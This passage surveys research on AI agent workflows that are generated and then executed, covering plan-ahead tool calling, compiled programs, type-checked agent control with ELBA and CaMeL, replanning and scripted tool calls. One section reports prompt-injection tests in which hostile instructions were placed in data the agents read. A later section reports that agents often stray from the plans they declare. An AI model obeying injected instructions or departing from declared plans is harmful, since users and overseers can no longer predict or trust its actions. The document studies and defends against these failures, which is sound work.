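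One obstacle is compute, because each candidate graph needs training before it can be scored fairly. A first experiment could use less by having a general model write 20 typed graphs for FinQA, discarding those that fail the type check, and training only the few that score best untrained. Comparing the best trained graph with Lin and colleagues' hand-designed workflow would show whether a model can choose useful intermediate types.

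## What is known about generating a workflow first and executing it afterwards?

In a generate-then-execute system, a model writes a complete workflow and software then runs it as written. MetaFlow and most other workflow generators work this way, but their developers mostly measured how often the workflows gave correct answers. Generating the whole workflow first also lets a type checker or a person inspect it before it runs, and the run may need few or no model calls. The disadvantage is that the model makes its decisions before seeing any results.

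### Plans with blanks for the results

Two planners from 2023, ReWOO and LLMCompiler, applied this order to tool calls. In ReWOO, a single model call writes all the tool calls in advance and uses placeholders for results that don't exist yet. For the question of which of two films has the older director, the plan might be:

1. E1 = director("film A")
2. E2 = director("film B")
3. E3 = birth_date(E1)
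4. E4 = birth_date(E2)

Software runs the four look-ups and fills in each placeholder. A second model call then writes the answer from the plan and the results. The whole task takes two model calls, while a ReAct loop that makes one look-up at a time needs five, each with a longer prompt than the one before. LLMCompiler also uses the placeholders to work out which look-ups depend on others, so it can run the first two at the same time and then the other two.

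If film A has two directors, E1 will contain two names and the third look-up may fail. An agent loop would receive both names before choosing its next action. The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which planning once takes less computation than reasoning at every step, but an early failure can invalidate the rest of the plan.

A system's options for dealing with this depend partly on whether it keeps the workflow. Reusing a workflow leaves time to test it and spreads the effort of writing it over many runs. A system that writes a workflow for a single request has to rely on automatic checks.

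### Writing a program once and reusing it

Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, describe a system for business procedures that handle many similar cases. A person writes a specification that lists the inputs, the steps and the rules. Software then picks ready-made templates, which already contain things like database connections and retries, and a model writes the 20 to 50 lines of code specific to the procedure. Before anyone can use the program, it has to pass four stages of validation:

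1. Security: scanners search the code for known weaknesses, such as exposed passwords.
2. Syntax: tools check that the code parses and that its types fit together.
3. Execution: the program runs on test inputs in a sandbox, where it can't affect real systems.
4. Accuracy: software compares the program's outputs with known answers.

If the program fails a stage, the model receives the errors and writes the code again.

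One of their examples decides whether an insurer should pay for a diabetes and weight-loss drug. The program calls a model once, to extract four facts from the patient's notes. Ordinary code then approves the request if the patient has type 2 diabetes, or has a body mass index of at least 30 and has already tried another treatment without success. If the blood sugar value is implausible, the program sends the case to a person. But if the notes give a body mass index of 29 and the model extracts 31, the program uses the wrong value because it is plausible.

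Trooskens and colleagues tested 400 structured tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), in which a system has to choose the right function and give it the right inputs. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program for each task, and 384 of the 400 (96%) passed. The accuracy stage caught the other 16. The finished programs ran without any model calls, in about 4.5 milliseconds, compared with 2 seconds for a direct call to the model.

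A program like this pays for itself after

n = G / (r − c)

runs, where G is the number of tokens needed to generate it, r is the number a direct call uses each time, and c is the number the finished program uses each time. Here G = 9,600, r = 552 and c = 0, so n = 9,600 / 552 = 17.4. After 17 runs, direct calls would have used 9,384 tokens, slightly fewer than the program took to write. After 18, they would have used 9,936. Over 1,000 runs, the program saves 98% of the tokens.

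The break-even point in money is less certain, because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens at the prices in the paper. At those prices, a direct call costs 2.15 cents. Generating the program would cost 14 cents if all 9,600 tokens were input and 72 cents if they were all output, so it would pay for itself after between 7 and 34 runs. People's time matters more than the cost of tokens. If writing the specification and the known answers takes an extra hour that costs $50, the program needs about 2,300 more runs to recover that cost.

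The calculation also assumes that the same kind of task keeps coming back. Each program was written for a single task, and Trooskens and colleagues measured repeatability by running identical inputs, so the results don't show how well a program works when a request is worded differently. If requests arrive as sentences, a program that never calls a model has to extract the inputs by fixed rules, like the text-matching programs that Kumar and colleagues' learner produced. Trooskens and colleagues give no success rate for direct calls on these 400 tasks, so we can't tell whether the saving came with a loss or a gain in accuracy.

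### Programs that still need a model

Fixed rules worked badly on messier input in Trooskens and colleagues' other test, which used 5,680 scanned invoices from many companies, with different layouts and errors in the scanned text. Pattern matching alone correctly extracted 20.3% of the key fields, such as the date and the total. The researchers therefore also tested a version in which code sets the order of the steps and calls a model with a fixed prompt and schema to extract the fields.

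| Method | Key fields | Line items | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching only | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 ms |
| Generated program that calls a model | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 s |
| Direct call to the model | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 s |
| AutoGen (a framework for teams of agents) | 77.8% | 78.9% | 13.7 s |

The generated program did exactly as well as a direct call on key fields and better on line items, the rows that list what the customer bought. It was also faster in the typical case, but about 10% of invoices needed retries, and the slowest took three minutes. The retries raised the mean time to 10.3 seconds, almost four times the median, so the running time was hard to predict even though the steps were fixed.

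Trooskens and colleagues give no break-even point for invoices. Because the program still calls the model on every run, c is no longer zero and the saving per run shrinks. If generation again took 9,600 tokens and the program used 500 tokens per invoice instead of 552, it would need 185 runs to break even. If it used as many tokens as a direct call, it would never break even. Accuracy, typical speed and being able to inspect the code are therefore better reasons than token savings to use a generated program for such documents. Most of the researchers, including the lead authors, work for XY.AI Labs, so it is more important that others repeat the tests.

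### Checking a new program before it runs

When each request gets its own program, nobody can prepare known answers to check it against, but a type checker can still reject a program that breaks a rule. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, a system that uses type checking this way. ELBA uses Haskell, where a program's type also shows what outside effects it can have, such as writing a file. The developer gives ELBA a request, a list of functions the model may use and the type the program must have. The model then writes a program. If the type checker returns an error, the model has to fix it before ELBA will run the program.

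Their main example is an agent that compiles bibliographies. The developer wants every entry in the file to come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers, because models sometimes make up references. The agent gets three functions:

- dblpSearch finds papers on a subject.
- dblpFetchBib fetches the record of one paper and returns it with the type "Trusted Bib".
- appendToBibFile adds a record to the file, and accepts only a Trusted Bib.

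Code outside the library can't create or change a Trusted Bib, so a model can get one only by fetching it from DBLP. The program also can't use Haskell's ordinary function for writing files, because its declared type doesn't allow that effect. Within these limits, the model can write any code, for example to sort the records by year or keep only those from one conference.

The types declared in the maths workflow describe only the form of the data, whereas Trusted Bib also guarantees where it came from. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 requests with Claude Sonnet 5. A conventional agent with a web search tool got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while ELBA made no such errors in 925. The conventional agent also used about four times as many model calls and 65 times as many input tokens.

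### What the soundness theorem covers

Zhou and colleagues prove a general version of this guarantee. They write traces(e) for the set of possible sequences of tool calls with outside effects when program e runs. A type t enforces a property P if, for every program e,

⊢ e : t ⟹ P(traces(e))

If e has type t, everything e can do satisfies P. For the bibliography, P is the rule that only records from DBLP reach the file. The theorem is that any property the language's types enforce for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call a model.

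The proof replaces each model call with an ordinary function that gets a program from the model, checks its type, and either runs it or returns nothing. The result is an ordinary program that makes the same tool calls as the original, so the language's existing guarantee applies to it. A generated program can contain further model calls, so Zhou and colleagues repeat the replacement at every level, using induction on how deeply the calls are nested.

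The theorem limits what any program the model writes can do, but it doesn't guarantee that the program completes the task. A file of genuine records on the wrong subject satisfies the rule, and so does an empty file. The guarantee also depends on the developer's library being correct. If dblpFetchBib had a bug and returned the wrong paper, the record would still count as trusted. Haskell also has a few functions that bypass its types, so the developer has to use a compiler setting that forbids them.

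Some rules also need checks while the program runs. ELBA can use LIO, an existing Haskell library, to track where data came from and where it may go. LIO checks its rules during the run, so a program that passes the type checker can still stop halfway, after some of its actions have taken effect.

### How many tasks the checked programs complete

Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL, an earlier system whose model writes the program before it reads any of the data. Both systems had one attempt at each of 21 office tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, with four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives the range across the models:

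| System | Tasks completed with security rules | Tasks completed without them |
|---|---|---|
| ELBA | 8–10 of 21 | 14–18 of 21 |
| CaMeL | 4–6 of 21 | 13–17 of 21 |

With the rules switched on, ELBA and CaMeL each completed fewer than half of the tasks. ELBA completed six to eight fewer tasks than it did without them, and CaMeL nine to twelve fewer. One of ELBA's rules reduces an agent's permissions once it has read data from an untrusted source, which can also block a legitimate task that needs both the data and the lost permissions. ELBA rarely failed to write a program that passed the type checker. On average, it needed about one retry in every eight runs, and it used up its retries in only 7 of 2,688 runs.

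Zhou and colleagues also ran tests with hostile instructions in the data. All the models resisted the benchmark's own attacks, even without the rules. The researchers then simulated a worse case in which the attack always takes over the part of the system that reads it. The rules stopped every attack, while up to 42% succeeded without them. But the rules again reduced the share of tasks completed, from 67%–76% to 40%–48%.

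### Checking each part as it appears

ELBA checks a whole program at a time, whereas Pact, a typed language for agent workflows presented in June 2026, checks each part against the surrounding program as soon as a model generates it. A part can be a type that later data must fit, a workflow that runs as a subroutine, or a rule that restricts later steps. If a part doesn't fit, Pact tries to repair it so that a long task can continue without starting again.

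Compared with programs that test for errors using ordinary assertions, which stop a program if a condition is false, Pact used almost a third as many output tokens and took half as long. These savings show that catching faults early reduces the tokens and time needed for repairs, but not that the repaired workflows give better answers. Pact also comes close to one part of Lin and colleagues' proposal, because the model can write the types as well as the steps. However, it deals with checking and repairing workflows, not with training the steps.

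### Acting without seeing the results

A well-typed program can still be a bad response to the data it receives. Chang, Geng and Chang (2026) point out in *Mnemosyne* that a generated action can have valid syntax but be out of date, impossible to carry out or in conflict with another action. For example, a workflow might check that a product is in stock, wait for a manager's approval and then promise delivery, even though someone else bought the last item during the wait.

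*As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy a model loses when it acts without seeing results. It tested agents in text-based simulations of a household and of science experiments, and in a household simulation shown in images. One version chose a single action at a time, as in ReAct. A batched version wrote up to five actions in one call and carried them all out without looking at the results. The third version also wrote batches, but it predicted the outcome of each action and replanned as soon as an outcome didn't match its prediction.

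| Environment | One action at a time | Blind batches | Batches with replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household (text) | 88.8 | 83.6 | 88.6 |
| Science experiments (text) | 89.4 | 82.6 | 88.9 |
| Household (images) | 66.9 | 56.6 | 67.8 |
| Tokens used, weighted by price | 1.00 | 0.38–0.57 | 0.65–0.71 |

Acting without seeing the result of each step lowered the average score across several models by 5 to 10 points out of 100, even though the models never planned more than five actions ahead. A complete workflow can be much longer, so the loss could be larger. In the *AgentOrch* results on business procedures, agent loops also outperformed workflows written in advance.

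### Branches, new programs and new plans

The most predictable remedy is to write branches into the workflow before it runs. A plan for the question about film directors could include a rule for films with two directors. People and software can still inspect every possible path, though there may be too many to test, since ten independent two-way branches give 1,024 paths. Branches also help only in situations the model planned for, which might not include film A having two remakes with the same title.

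ELBA's programs can instead call the model again with what they have found. In the bibliography example, the program can fetch the first search result and pass it to a new model call, which writes another program that might refine the search or add the record to the file. The new program must follow the same rules as the one that called it, or stricter ones. Zhou and colleagues can therefore still guarantee that every entry comes from DBLP, although nobody can know in advance which steps the workflow will take.

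These calls also make it hard to predict how much computation a request will need. The soundness proof assumes a limit on how deeply calls can be nested, but not on how many calls each program makes. If there are five levels and every program above the last makes three calls, a single request could lead to 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 model calls. A program that makes one call for every search result could need many more. In the Slack tests, ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because of the additional calls.

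Zhu and colleagues' third version uses replanning. The model writes a short prediction of each action's result in advance, such as "You move the glass cup to the oven". For text, software converts the prediction and the actual result into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compares them. If they differ too much, the software discards the rest of the batch and prompts the model for a new plan. It skips the comparison for actions that only gather information, such as looking around a room, because their results can't be predicted. It also discards any later actions in the batch that do more than gather information.

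This recovered almost all of the lost accuracy while using about 30% to 35% fewer tokens than choosing one action at a time. However, the system may execute little of each plan. Of the results that the software checked, only 67% matched the predictions in the text environments and 29% in the image environment. A batch of five actions runs to the end only if the first four results match. If matches were independent, that would happen about 20% of the time with text and less than 1% of the time with images. When batches stop early, the system behaves much like an agent loop, and its path is about as hard to predict.

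Replanning only after an error message takes less computation but misses some problems. Zhu and colleagues also tested a version that made a new plan only when the environment reported a failed action. It scored 3.7 points lower than their method on the text household and 5.2 points lower on the science experiments. Their method still can't detect a bad plan whose steps all go as predicted, or undo an action that has already happened, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

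Replanning also needs a rule for when to stop. Yue and colleagues describe AgentConductor, which runs a workflow and then uses the outcome and the cost to write a new one for the same problem. It repeats this until it succeeds or runs out of budget. They note that workflows with more freedom to change are harder to validate, stop and keep within budget, and suggest allowing only as much flexibility as the task needs.

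A looser approach is to write a plan in words and let an agent loop carry it out. The loop can respond to anything it finds, but the plan no longer determines its steps. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) tested this on household tasks, websites and software repair. Only about 22% to 45% of runs kept the structure of the plan, and the agents strayed more from longer plans. Some of these changes may have been sensible responses to new information, but a plan still makes a run predictable only if code carries it out.

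### Short programs inside an agent loop

The big AI companies now offer a compromise, in which the model writes short programs during an agent loop. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking whether 20 employees kept to their budgets. With ordinary tool calls, the model may make 20 separate requests and read thousands of expense lines. It can instead write one script that looks up all 20 employees and returns only those who overspent. Each script is a small generate-then-execute workflow, and the model reads its result before deciding what to do next.

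Anthropic's own measurements show when this helps:

| Task | Effect on results | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Project management with 75 tools | No change in accuracy | 38% fewer billed input tokens |
| Web research | 11% better on average | 24% fewer input tokens |
| Simulated customer service (τ²-bench) | No change in scores | About 8% more expensive |

In the customer service test, each turn needed only one or two sequential tool calls, so a script had little to combine. Anthropic advises against scripts when the model has to reason about each result before making the next call. It doesn't name the model it tested on project management and customer service. The web research figure measures the effect of adding scripts to basic search tools.

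OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) introduced a similar feature in July 2026. The accompanying guide, *Programmatic Tool Calling*, recommends scripts when the control flow is predictable and code can condense the results. It recommends ordinary tool calls when each result should influence the next decision, and by default for actions that change data or need approval. The guide has no measurements, but OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) quotes a customer, the financial research company Rogo, which says its agents produced work of the same quality with 21% fewer input tokens.

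*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) independently compared scripts with ordinary tool calls on more models, running 14 from OpenAI and Anthropic on 309 tasks from a newer version of BFCL. Eleven did as well or better with scripts. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini did 20 to 27 points worse, because they often wrote line breaks incorrectly and their scripts wouldn't run. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 72.2% with ordinary calls to 82.8% with scripts, but its score with ordinary calls was unusually low. GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 81.9% with ordinary calls.

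Scripts were most clearly useful for large numbers of calls. Claude Sonnet 5 started to leave out ordinary tool calls when a task needed about 70 at once, but its scripts made all 100 calls in the largest test. The results for chains of calls are less informative about real workflows, because the tools only recorded their inputs and never returned a real result. When one call depended on another, the model had to supply the value in between from its own knowledge, so Patel and colleagues didn't test whether scripts respond well to data that the model couldn't know in advance.

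Moving tool calls into scripts can also remove some type checks. Anthropic's feature doesn't support tools in strict mode, which forces a call's inputs to fit the tool's schema. It also doesn't accept a tool whose schema refers to itself, as Lin and colleagues' Expression does. A script therefore couldn't call a calculator that takes an Expression unless the developer limited how deeply expressions can be nested or described the inner ones less precisely.

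### Solving the task before writing the workflow

In *FlowMind*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reverse the order, so that execution comes before the workflow is generated. An agent first solves an example of the task with whatever tools it needs, then loses access to those tools and writes a workflow from the record of what it did. Liu and colleagues argue that a model does worse when it has to solve a problem and describe the solution as a workflow at the same time. In one test, agents in an ordinary loop often did most of the task correctly but then did not write the workflow, which accounted for 133 of 200 failures.

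They tested the approach on 141 artificial tasks in areas such as maths and data processing, and ran each workflow on new inputs to see whether it gave the right answers. For comparison, other agents built the workflow while solving the task, either in a ReAct loop or by making a complete plan first. The table gives the share of tasks passed:

| Model | ReAct loop | ReAct loop, workflow afterwards | Plan first | Plan first, workflow afterwards |
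|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 18.4% | 17.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.9% | 21.3% | 20.6% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.3% | 21.3% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.3% | 26.2% | 24.1% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 23.4% | 32.6% | 35.5% |

Writing the workflow after solving the task usually helped, but less so with the larger models. For GPT-5, the gain over planning first was about four tasks out of 141, and in the ReAct loop, solving first made the results slightly worse. The agents that planned first could use the tools while they built the workflow, so this doesn't show how solving first compares with writing a program before using any tools, as CaMeL does.

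Most of the workflows failed, whichever method produced them. With Qwen3-8B, workflows based on a successful run passed 26% to 34% of the time, and those based on a failed run almost never passed. One likely reason is that the record of a run contains only the path the agent took. For example, if the order in that run was in stock, the record doesn't show what to do when an order is out of stock, so the model has to guess.

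The agent also has to act before there is a program to check. This is harmless for a maths problem, but an agent that works out how to issue refunds by issuing one can make a mistake with real consequences. And the workflow can't help with the request that produced it, so this order makes sense only if similar requests will follow. *PreAct* (2026) applies it to agents that operate software through the screen. When a task recurs, a verified program replaces the agent loop, so the model doesn't have to reason through every click again.
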